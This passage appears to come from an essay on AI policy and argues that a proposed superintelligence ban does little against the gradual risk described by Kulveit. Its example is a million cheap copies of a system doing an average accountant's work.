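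The ban he supports addresses the gradual danger less well. It covers superintelligence, whereas Kulveit's argument depends only on machines being good enough and cheaper than people. The ban would allow a million copies of a system that did an average accountant's work for a hundredth of the salary.
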